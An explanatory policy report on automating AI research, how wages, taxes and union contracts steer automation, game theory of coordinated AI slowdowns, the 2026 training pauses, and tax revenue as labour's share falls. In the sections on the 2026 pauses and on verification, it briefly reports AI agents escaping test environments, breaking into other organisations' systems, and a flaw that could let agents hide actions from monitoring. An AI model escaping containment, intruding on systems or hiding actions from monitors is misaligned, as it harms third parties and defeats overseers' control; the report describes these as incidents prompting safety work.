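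To find out whether computing power is a bottleneck, a company could randomly vary the staff and chips it gives to different teams. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling researchers alone would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, a shortage of chips is unlikely to stop the loop soon. Managers might guess badly, but their answers would at least be estimates of the right quantity.

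*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than people. It also proposes tracking whether automation speeds up AI capabilities more than safety research, and whether people can still oversee the work. Anthropic has published one figure of this kind, reporting that about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety in a sample week in July 2026.

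Companies disclose almost all such information voluntarily. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the disclosures patchy and argues that well-designed transparency rules could improve them. It also warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance even with better indicators. A government could reduce the conflict between transparency and commercial secrecy by requiring companies to give the figures to an official body in confidence. METR's assessment shows that outsiders can do this kind of work inside a company, but Anthropic invited METR in and decided what the public could see.

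## Whether wages and policy change what firms automate

Firms decide which tasks to give AI, however fast it improves, and most proposals for steering automation assume that wages, taxes and contracts influence those decisions. The best evidence for this assumption comes from factory machinery, but that evidence is less informative about AI, which costs little to copy and improves within months.

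### How machine makers respond to wages

In *Induced Automation Innovation* (2024), Hémous, Olsen and colleagues tested whether companies invent more labour-saving machines when low-skill labour becomes more expensive. Patent offices don't record which patents are for automation, so the researchers searched about 268,000 European machinery patent applications for terms such as "robot", "numerical control" and "labor". They then calculated the share of patents in each narrow category of technology that contained at least one of these terms. In the top 5% of categories, that share was more than 48%. They counted every patent in those categories as automation, including patents whose text they didn't have.

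This method misclassifies some patents, but the resulting measure correlates with the expected effects of automation. US industries that used more automation-heavy machinery lost more routine work between 1980 and 1998. In manufacturing, each extra percentage point in the share of automation patents was associated with a further fall in the labour share of about 1.3 points a decade.

Simply comparing wages with patents would be misleading, because automation itself changes wages and an economic boom can raise both. Hémous and colleagues got around this by using the fact that machine makers sell abroad. They estimated how much each company depended on each of 41 countries from where it had filed patents before 1995. They then averaged low-skill labour costs across its markets:

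customers' labour cost = sum over countries of (country's weight × low-skill labour cost there).

Suppose two Japanese companies make packaging machines. One sells 60% of them in France and 40% in the United States, and the other does the reverse. If low-skill pay starts out equal in both countries and then rises 10% in France, labour costs rise 6% for the first company's customers and 4% for the second's. If the first company then patents more automation than the second, a change in the Japanese economy can't easily explain the difference, because both companies are Japanese.

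The data cover 3,236 companies between 1997 and 2011. These companies produced more than half of the world's automation inventions in machinery, counting only inventions with patent applications in at least two countries. A 1% rise in low-skill wages led to 2% to 5% more automation patents two years later. The same companies' other machinery patents showed no clear response, so wages changed the direction of their research as well as the amount. As a check, Hémous and colleagues replaced each country's wage history with that of a randomly chosen country, repeated the analysis 4,000 times, and found no effect on average.

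Higher pay for graduates instead reduced automation patents by a similar percentage, probably because factories need skilled people to program and maintain the machines. In most of the estimates, the two effects largely cancel out if all wages rise together. Machinery makers therefore respond mainly to the cost of low-skill workers relative to high-skill ones. If so, a payroll tax cut for everyone would do little to slow this kind of invention, while a cut limited to low-paid jobs could do much more.

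Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 reduced social contributions on low-paid jobs, subsidised wages for people who struggled to find work and cut long-term unemployment benefits. Low-skill labour costs stopped rising, while high-skill costs kept growing. Foreign companies that depended on the German market then patented less automation. Between 2005 and 2010, automation patenting by a company with a tenth of its market in Germany fell about 27% behind that of a company with none.

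The direction of this effect supports the main result, but its size is hard to explain. Low-skill pay in Germany fell 12.3% relative to high-skill pay, compared with the rest of the world. With an elasticity of 2.5, a company that sold only in Germany should have cut its automation patents by about 31%, and a company with a tenth of its market there by only about 3%. Hémous and colleagues present the 27% and the 31% as consistent, but the two figures apply to companies with very different exposure to Germany. Something other than relative wages probably contributed to the effect, which faded after 2010.

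### When workers become scarce

Governments sometimes make labour scarce on purpose. In 1964 the United States ended the Bracero programme, which had let Mexican workers do seasonal jobs on American farms. It excluded almost half a million of them, hoping to improve pay and employment for the farm workers who remained. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had not. If farmers had gone on growing the same crops in the same way, wages should have risen most in the states that lost the most workers.

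They found no detectable effect on wages or employment. The effect may not have been zero, but an earlier version of the study, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), ruled out the wage rise that theory predicts when technology stays the same. In that version, they attributed the result partly to farmers responding to the policy by switching to crops and technologies that needed less labour. Some economists had predicted in the 1960s that mechanisation would cancel out any gain.

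Population ageing also makes some workers scarce, and today's automation can't have caused the ageing. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) argue that the shortage is of middle-aged people who do manual production work. They measured ageing by the ratio of older workers to those aged 36 to 55. Countries that aged faster adopted more robots and developed more automation technology, and American local labour markets showed a similar pattern in robot-related activity. As they had predicted, the response was stronger in industries that relied more on middle-aged workers. In industries that were easier to automate, productivity improved and the labour share fell relative to other industries. But some fast-ageing countries, such as Germany, Japan and South Korea, also have large car and electronics industries, which use many robots whatever the age of the workforce.

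Immigration provides a test in the opposite direction. Lewis (2011) found that American factories adopted less automation where immigration had increased the supply of low-skill workers. Hémous and colleagues converted his results and those on ageing into elasticities so that they could compare them with their own:

| Source of the change in labour costs | What responded | Response to a 1% rise in pay |
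|---|---|---|
| Low-skill wages in 41 countries | Automation patents | 2% to 5% |
| Minimum wages in 22 countries | Automation patents | 1.4% to 2.6% |
| Ageing | Robot adoption | 3.9% |
| Ageing | Automation patents | 1.5% |
| Immigration to the United States | Adoption of factory automation | 3.6% |

The last three figures are rough, because each combines separate estimates and requires several assumptions. They also refer to the pay of blue-collar or low-skill workers relative to others. Still, such similar results from such different events would be surprising if wages had no influence on automation.

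### Higher wages can speed up replacement

Firms evidently respond to incentives, so policy could influence what they automate. But a policy that raises low-skill pay also gives machine makers a reason to develop machines that replace the workers it is supposed to help. With an elasticity of 2, a 10% rise in the minimum wage across all of a company's markets would lead it to file about 21% more automation patents.

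Firms that buy machines also respond to higher wages. Hémous and colleagues cite Fan, Hu and Tang (2021), who found that higher minimum wages led Chinese firms to adopt robots, and Lordan and Neumark (2018), who found that minimum wage increases displaced workers in jobs that machines could do. This doesn't make a higher minimum wage a mistake, because workers who keep their jobs earn more, and patents don't measure job losses. In the United States, manufacturing industries that used more automation lost jobs, but automation had no clear effect on employment across the whole economy.

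The effect on invention can also build up over time. Once every firm has bought a particular machine, a wage rise can't increase its sales, but inventors can keep improving on one another's work. Hémous and colleagues simulated a permanent 10% fall in high-skill pay relative to low-skill pay. Automation's share of machinery inventions rose by an average of 4.3 percentage points over 15 years, and companies' direct response to wages accounted for less than half of that. The simulation leaves out that more automation would likely push low-skill pay back down, so it probably overstates the long-run effect.

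A government can avoid some of this conflict by topping up low wages. If an employer pays $12 an hour and the state adds $3, the worker receives $15, but automating the job still saves the employer money only if the machine costs less than $12 an hour. However, taxpayers have to fund the $3.

### Tax breaks for machines

Many countries use the tax system to encourage firms to buy machines. One common method is bonus depreciation, which lets a firm deduct part of a machine's cost from its taxable profit immediately instead of over several years. *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026) summarises two studies of it. Zwick and Mahon (2017) estimated that a further 20 percentage points of bonus depreciation raised investment in eligible equipment by 10% to 17%. Eichfelder and colleagues (2023) found that investment fell by 17% to 20% when a 40% bonus ended.

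These responses are large for the small amounts of money involved. In Braun's example, a 40% bonus on a $100,000 machine is worth only about $1,800 to a firm with a 24% tax rate. But the studies cover equipment in general, so although they show that tax breaks change the pace of investment, they don't show whether the machines replaced anyone.

South Korea provides a test specific to automation. It has given firms a tax credit for automated equipment, including robots, since 2002. In 2018 it cut the credit from 5% to 3% of the purchase price for medium-sized firms and from 3% to 1% for large ones, while small firms kept theirs at 7%. Some saw this as the beginnings of a robot tax, according to *Don't tax the robot* (2025), a Korea Times opinion piece that opposes such taxes. The cut added about $440 to the cost of an average Korean-made robot, which sold for around $22,000.

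Braun and her co-authors found that industries with more affected firms cut back more on robots. After the reform, the most exposed two-fifths of industries installed about 76% fewer robots than the least exposed two-fifths, allowing for existing differences. Korean industries also installed about 30% fewer than the same industries in Japan, although a second estimate of this gap was statistically unclear.

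The credit is unlikely to explain all of this. Braun cites an analysis of tax records by Kang and colleagues (2024), who found that only about 5% of small firms and almost 25% of large ones used the credit. Yet affected firms cut their total investment by about 3% of their assets, in a sample where average investment was 6% of assets. If only the quarter that used the credit had responded, those firms would have had to cut investment by about 12% of their assets.

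Other policies changed at the same time. Doh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The economic effects of a rapid increase in the minimum wage*, report that South Korea's minimum wage rose from 53% to 63% of the median wage between 2017 and 2019. If this pushed small firms towards machines more than it pushed large ones, affected firms would seem to have cut back more than they did. The corporate tax rate for the most profitable companies also changed in 2018. Braun leaves those companies out of the comparison between firms, but the industry robot counts still include them.

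The effect on jobs is even less certain. An earlier version of the study, *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), reported that affected firms hired more people. The later version limits this finding to firms with easier access to finance and finds no clear effect on average. Kang and colleagues found that employment rose by about 3.8% at firms of a certain size, while earnings per worker fell. The minimum wage could account for part of that rise too. Doh and colleagues find that it reduced employment at manufacturing firms by about 3%. If small firms lost more of those jobs, larger firms would seem to be hiring by comparison even if they were not.

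Firms with easier access to finance also had higher sales and profits after the reform. Braun takes this as a sign that the credit had encouraged them to buy robots that weren't worth their full price, which would be a form of excess automation. Firms short of cash simply invested less. So the reform probably slowed robot adoption, but it is much less clear that workers as a group gained.

Cutting a tax credit is simpler than introducing an automation tax, because officials already have a list of eligible machines. But Korea has little left to cut for large firms, whose remaining credit is only one percentage point.

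Support for technology doesn't always lead firms to replace workers, either. Braun cites Hirvonen and colleagues (2022), who studied a Finnish subsidy for new technology. Firms used it to make new kinds of products rather than to make the same ones with fewer people. A government that finances machines could therefore try to influence how firms use them, for example by favouring applications that involve a new product.

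### Redirecting research, from dirty cars to clean ones

The clearest evidence that prices can redirect research comes from the car industry. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) weighted each car company's markets much as the patent study above did, but used fuel prices instead of wages. When fuel became more expensive, companies patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Hémous and colleagues report that the elasticities were between 0.5 and 3.

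Expensive fuel favours clean cars because an electric car doesn't burn petrol. AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them both need computing power, so a tax on computing power would make both more expensive. The tax would encourage companies to develop more efficient models, but those models wouldn't necessarily be better for workers. To redirect AI as fuel prices redirected cars, a government would have to tax or subsidise particular uses of it. But a firm can change how it uses a general-purpose model much more easily than a car maker can change an engine.

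### Contracts that limit automation

Workers can also bargain over automation directly. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in autumn 2024, and in 2025 they ratified a contract that raises their pay by 62% over six years. The contract forbids full automation and allows semi-automated equipment only with job guarantees. Without these limits, the pay rise would have made automated cranes much more attractive to employers. The contract slows automation at these ports, but it expires in 2030, and employers will then negotiate again with higher wages and probably better machines. It also does not stop manufacturers from developing port equipment for other countries.

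In 1960, the West Coast dockworkers' union accepted labour-saving machinery in return for a fund that paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The agreement let employers decide how fast to automate and changed who gained from it.

Hollywood screenwriters also bargained mainly over how the gains from AI are shared. Their 2023 contract, which followed a strike of almost five months, allows studios to use AI but limits how they can use it against writers. A studio can't force a writer to use AI, and it must tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material. It also can't use an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit, so it has one less reason to start with one.

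These rules don't depend on what AI costs or how good the latest model is, so they suit a fast-changing technology better than a fixed tax rate does. But they bind only the companies that sign them, so a new company could make films entirely with AI and never hire a union writer. Ports are easier to protect because a rival can't easily open another harbour nearby.

German works councils can't ban a technology in this way, though since 2021 they have been able to bring in an outside expert, at the employer's expense, to assess AI. Their effect on robot use is hard to isolate because large firms are more likely to have a works council and also buy more robots. Braun cites Dauth and colleagues (2021) among the studies that found robots did not reduce overall employment. That study covers Germany, where works councils may have encouraged firms to retrain people instead of dismissing them, but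 the employment figures alone can't show that.

### When AI is much cheaper than a worker

Small changes in price matter most when a machine costs about as much as a worker. A 2% rise in the price of a robot can change a decision that was already close. If a clerk handles an insurance claim for $3 and AI does it for $1, a 2% rise makes no difference. To keep the work with the clerk, a tax would have to make up the whole gap:

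| Cost of AI per claim | Tax per claim needed to match the clerk | The same tax as a percentage of AI's cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $2.00 | 200% |
| $0.50 | $2.50 | 500% |
| $0.25 | $2.75 | 1,100% |

As AI gets cheaper, a tax set as a percentage of its price soon becomes useless, while a tax on each task needs only modest increases to stay effective. The Korea Times mentions proposals for a "token tax" on the small pieces of text that language models process, but this tax would weaken whenever a new model needed fewer tokens for the same task. Any tax high enough to close a large gap between the cost of AI and wages would almost amount to a ban.

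The price of the model is often only part of what AI costs. A firm also has to connect the model to its other systems, check its output and reorganise work around it. These costs can bring the total much closer to a worker's pay, so wages and taxes may still affect whether firms adopt AI. Wages and taxes probably matter less once a firm has made those changes and can automate further tasks at little extra cost.

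Korean data suggest that AI and robots have affected employment differently so far. The Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption* describes a 2024 Bank of Korea study in which firms that adopted robots cut employment by about 2% compared with firms that did not, while AI seemed to create some jobs. The job gains may have appeared because growing firms are more likely to try AI, and the study covers early uses of it. Jeong and Jo, in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Employment and Wages*, find that large electronics and car companies account for most adoption. Large firms received the smallest tax credit for automation, so the credit is unlikely to have been their main reason for adopting. Neither study shows whether higher wages lead firms to adopt more AI.

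How graduates' pay affects automation today is also an open question. High graduate pay discouraged factory automation because the machines required graduate workers. Much of today's AI does work that graduates do, so their high pay could encourage its development. AlphaGalileo's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, a press release on the patent study, reports that the researchers want further work on this. If high graduate pay now encourages automation, the self-correcting mechanism might apply to office work too, though only weakly where developers sell to many occupations.

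Wages, like slow laws, may also influence automation too late. Machinery patents responded most strongly to wages after about two years, and AI companies may release several generations of models in that time.

A single country also has limited influence over what inventors do. In the patent study, even the United States made up only about a fifth of the average machine maker's market, so a 10% rise in American low-skill pay would raise customers' average labour costs by about 2% and automation patents by between 4% and 11%. The same pay rise in a country with 2% of the market would increase patents by no more than about 1%. If AI developers respond to their worldwide market in a similar way, most governments have far more influence over how firms at home use AI than over what the developers build.

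## Whether companies and governments can slow down together

Rivals sometimes hold back together, and game theory, the study of decisions that depend on what others do, gives fairly exact conditions for when they can. People who think competition makes automation inevitable expect any attempt at restraint to fail, because an AI developer that slows down alone may fall behind.

### When an agreement to hold back is stable

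Suppose two AI companies choose in every round of development whether to hold back or race. Each earns 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a single round, each company earns more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and earn 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had held back.

When the game repeats, a company also has to consider how its rival will respond. Suppose both hold back until one sees the other racing, and from then on both race. A company that cheats gains 2 a round until its rival notices and loses 2 a round afterwards. Let *d* be the value of the next round compared with the present one, so that with a *d* of 0.5, a payoff next round counts half as much as the same payoff now. If the rival notices after one round, cheating doesn't pay as long as

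3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

The left side is the value of earning 3 in every round, and the right side is the value of earning 5 once and 1 ever after. The condition simplifies to *d* ≥ 0.5. If the rival needs two rounds to notice, the cheater earns 5 twice and the condition becomes *d*² ≥ 0.5, so *d* must be at least about 0.71. If the rival needs *n* rounds, the condition is *d*ⁿ ≥ 0.5, so *d* must be at least about 0.84 for four rounds and 0.92 for eight.

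Two companies that both want to slow down can fail to do so just because neither can see what the other is doing. If each values a payoff in the next round at 0.6 times the same payoff now, their agreement holds if inspectors catch a breach within one round but collapses if detection takes two.

Faster progress makes restraint harder, but not simply because more rounds fit into a year. If rounds get shorter and nothing else changes, the next round also arrives sooner and is worth more, which cancels out the effect. The trouble comes if any round might settle the race. Suppose each round has a 10% chance of ending the race for good, so companies value the next one at 0.9, and a breach takes six months to discover:

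| Length of a round | Rounds before discovery | 0.9ⁿ (must be at least 0.5) | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 3 months | 2 | 0.81 | Yes |
| 1 month | 6 | 0.53 | Barely |
| 2 weeks | 13 | 0.25 | No |

With two-week rounds, inspectors would have to discover a breach within 12 weeks for the agreement to hold. Faster progress may also make cheating more tempting. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 5, companies would have to value the next round at least 0.75 times as much as the current one, even if a rival noticed after one round.

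Threatening to race forever after a breach is harsher than necessary, and a single false alarm would end the agreement. If companies instead race for only two rounds after a breach and then hold back again, restraint still works when they value the next round about 0.62 times as much as the current one and notice a breach after one round.

Getting started is a separate problem. Racing is stable too, because a company that holds back alone earns nothing until its rival joins in.

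### The training pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the game, this corresponds to a company that refuses a payoff of 0 while its rival earns 5.

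Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless both stopped some of their training later in the year. Between them, they stopped both pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for successful attempts at a task.

| Who stopped | What stopped | For how long | What a rival did |
|---|---|---|---|
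| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | Anthropic paused some riskier training for several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | OpenAI proposed shared limits |

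OpenAI's summer pause came after its AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into other organisations' systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued while the largest was paused. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the largest run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic disclosed its own summer pause in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

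The September pause was broader but shorter. A research model had gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents broke out by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause.

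Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that it wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its developers intend. He calls six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would give up half of a three-month lead.

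But the company kept doing smaller-scale research, which will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. These moves may slow it more than the six-week delay, since the staff could be away from capabilities work for much longer. Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, though Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

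Each company could make and reverse these decisions on its own, and did make them alone. The pauses show that a leading developer can withstand stopping for days or weeks. They are much weaker evidence about mutual restraint, because neither company made its pause conditional on what the other did.

### Calls for a common pace

By August, the pauses had briefly made the AI race look like a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) makes this comparison but notes that AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. They also had nobody who could see what every company was doing, as a race official can see every car.

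The phrase "pacing the frontier" was already in use by then and was the title of an open letter. A letter like this can show companies that others would welcome restraint, which may help them start slowing down, but this one did not stop any training or bind anyone.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, those countries' governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. But he believes an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce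 the risk.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* judges that neither Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nor Elon Musk of xAI endorsed Anthropic's full plan. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Companies would then still be free to use an unreleased model to build the next one.

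President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". But on 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and no court can enforce it. Rivals signed the same text, which they had not done for the earlier pauses, but a company could meet all the accord's terms and still develop AI as fast as it can.

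Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but asks for a law with speed limits on AI that improves itself. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. UA.News observes that OpenAI did not set out what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

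### How a company could tell whether its rivals have slowed

OpenAI paused in September at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The game predicts that restraint will fail under these conditions.

Outsiders can't easily check a pause. Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer, argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see training begin. The one piece of independent support is Anthropic's October share prospectus, in which the company told investors it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so a delay likely happened, but a rival can't use the prospectus to confirm that the delay is still in force.

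OpenAI has offered to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and OpenAI considers the measure the closest thing it has to an IQ score for models. Publishing it regularly could reveal a sudden jump in ability. But laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes makes it difficult to compare companies, UA.News reports. OpenAI would also be reporting its own scores, and could leave out a model it wanted to hide.

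Amodei thinks evaluators inside the companies are the key to verification, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. They could inspect training as it happens, so breaches would be noticed sooner. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have not given the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. In October, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

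Even an evaluator with full access helps rivals restrain themselves only if they learn what it finds about one another. A shared evaluator could tell all the companies whether each was keeping to an agreed limit, without revealing how anyone trains its models. It would need to report often, since an annual report would give a cheater months to get ahead.

### What a law would add

Competing companies that agree to slow down may break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News. Amodei says some kinds of coordination need government support. Because laws take time, he wants companies to work on common standards in the meantime, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

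The legal worry has substance because a joint slowdown could raise the companies' profits. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slower race would suit the laboratories financially, since each new generation of models costs more than the last. If holding back together paid 4 a round instead of 3, restraint would hold even if companies valued the next round at only 0.25 times as much as the current one, or 0.5 times if a breach took two rounds to detect. Higher profits from a slowdown would make it more stable but also make it look more like a cartel. Companies outside the agreement can also lose from it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, and fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company's chips.

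A law could permit a joint slowdown and also punish cheating. Penalties can make up for slow inspection, but they soon have to be very large. Suppose companies value a gain next round at half the same gain now, and inspectors take two rounds to detect a breach. Cheating gains 2 now and 2 next round, which is worth 3 today, while the cooperation lost afterwards is worth only 1 today. A fine would have to be worth at least 2 today to deter cheating, and because the company pays it two rounds later, the fine would have to be at least 8. If inspectors found the breach after one round, no fine would be necessary.

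Amodei's proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor, with narrow exceptions for safety work. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days. If each round of building a successor takes three months, a 14-day wait lengthens it by about 15%, while a 90-day wait roughly doubles it. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which research is exempt as safety work. A law would have the same loophole unless someone other than the company made that decision. Amodei would also let a regulator decide which companies the law covers, which matters a great deal to start-ups and to developers who give their models away.

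Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined at most $1.5 billion, which it might accept to win the race. Losing European customers would hurt more, but neither penalty directly stops research with unreleased models.

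Illinois has an AI audit law. Audits can make restraint more stable, even where the law doesn't limit how fast companies move, because they help outsiders notice broken promises sooner. But thezvi doubts that reports and audits will have much effect if companies treat them as paperwork.

Local limits on data centres can slow companies down without any trust or agreement between rivals. Local opposition ended at least 20 American projects early in 2026. If a company that planned to triple its computing power every year can only double it, after two years it will have less than half of what it planned. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that political and regulatory constraints could considerably slow the deployment of AI that is technically ready.

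Turning down data centres is a crude way to steer AI. A county that does so is usually deciding about its own land, water or electricity, and the developer may build in the next state or abroad. The resulting shortage also hurts the companies that most need new sites, which could leave a company that already has plenty of chips further ahead.

### A slowdown that includes China

Amodei estimates that models from the leading US companies are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models in most cases. If China keeps its present pace, each month of American delay shortens that lead by a month, so the extra year or two he hopes for would exceed the lead. He would protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China and guarding models against theft and unauthorised copying. Chinese developers who learn from American models might also slow down if those models improved more slowly.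 Thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, which would leave more time.

These measures make it easier for the United States to slow down alone but harder to reach an agreement with China. Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* dismissed Amodei's September plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Chinese officials have little reason to accept a limit that would keep their companies permanently in second place.

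After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular discussions. Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next exchange was due by November. The announcement did not stop AI training in either country or limit its pace. The channel could still help a later agreement. If one side mistakes an accident for a deliberate breach, a quick explanation may prevent both from returning to the race, though the channel can't prove that the explanation is true.

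### Two treaties between the same rivals

The Cold War is a useful comparison because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union made two agreements in under ten years that turned out very differently.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. None of them has exploded one in the atmosphere since. Atmospheric tests spread radioactive material that other countries can detect, so a cheater could expect to be caught quickly. The three governments left out underground tests, which were harder to distinguish from earthquakes, because they couldn't agree on inspections, and they continued those tests until the early 1990s. France and China didn't sign, and China continued atmospheric tests until 1980, but the agreement survived without them.

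The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a weapons programme but got strong confirmation only in 1989, when a senior scientist defected. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

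The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, and it took about 14 years to confirm that the Soviet Union was violating it. If a round of the game lasts a year, a delay that long would require both sides to value the next round at least 0.95 times as much as the current one. Yet the United States didn't start making biological weapons again when it learned of the violation. It had given them up on its own in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them. A country can hold back alone when it has little to gain from racing, but few AI companies would say they have little to gain from their next model.

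AI resembles both cases. A large data centre takes years to build and uses as much electricity as a city, so a limit on its size would be fairly easy to check from outside. What researchers do with the chips inside is much easier to hide, as the work in the Soviet laboratories was. A limit on large training runs might therefore push companies towards smaller experiments and better algorithms, much as the test ban moved nuclear tests underground. Nuclear tests earned no revenue, but an AI company that holds back gives up sales as well as a strategic advantage.

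The test ban took almost five years to negotiate, enough time for about ten rounds of AI development at six months each.

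## Whether governments stay solvent and accountable as labour earns less

If no agreement slows automation in time, each government will have to cope with labour's falling share of income on its own. Taxes on work provide much of its revenue, and it will need that revenue more once labour is worth so little that steering can't help workers much. It may also have less reason to spend the money on people whose work it doesn't need. Either problem can occur without the other, as in an oil-rich dictatorship that is solvent but unaccountable, or a democracy that runs out of money.

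### How much revenue comes from work

Across the 38 mostly rich countries of the OECD, social security contributions supplied an average of 25.5% of tax revenue in 2023 and personal income tax another 23.7%, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025*. Value added tax brought in 20.5% and corporate income tax 11.9%.

Personal income tax also falls on dividends, pensions and self-employment income. The OECD (2025) split the tax by source for 29 countries and found that employees' pay provided 60% to 80% of it in 15, more in nine and less in five. With an average tax mix, a share of 60% to 80% means that social contributions and taxes on pay together make up roughly 40% to 45% of revenue. That leaves out the sales taxes people pay when they spend their wages.

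Governments have come to rely more on taxing labour. Between 2011 and 2023, tax revenue rose by 1.8% of GDP on average, and personal income tax accounted for half of the rise (OECD, 2025). In 2025, taxes made up 35.1% of the cost of employing a single worker on the average wage, according to *Taxing Wages 2026* (OECD, 2026). These taxes also encourage automation, which would shrink the tax base further.

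### A tax example

Suppose national income is 100. Labour gets 60 and pays 30% in tax, and owners of capital get 40 and pay 15%.

| | Labour's income | Capital's income | Revenue | Revenue as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 24 | 24% |
| Labour's share falls to 40% | 40 | 60 | 21 | 21% |
| The same, with capital taxed at 20% | 40 | 60 | 24 | 24% |
| Labour's share falls to 40%, but income grows by half, at the old tax rates | 60 | 90 | 31.5 | 21% |

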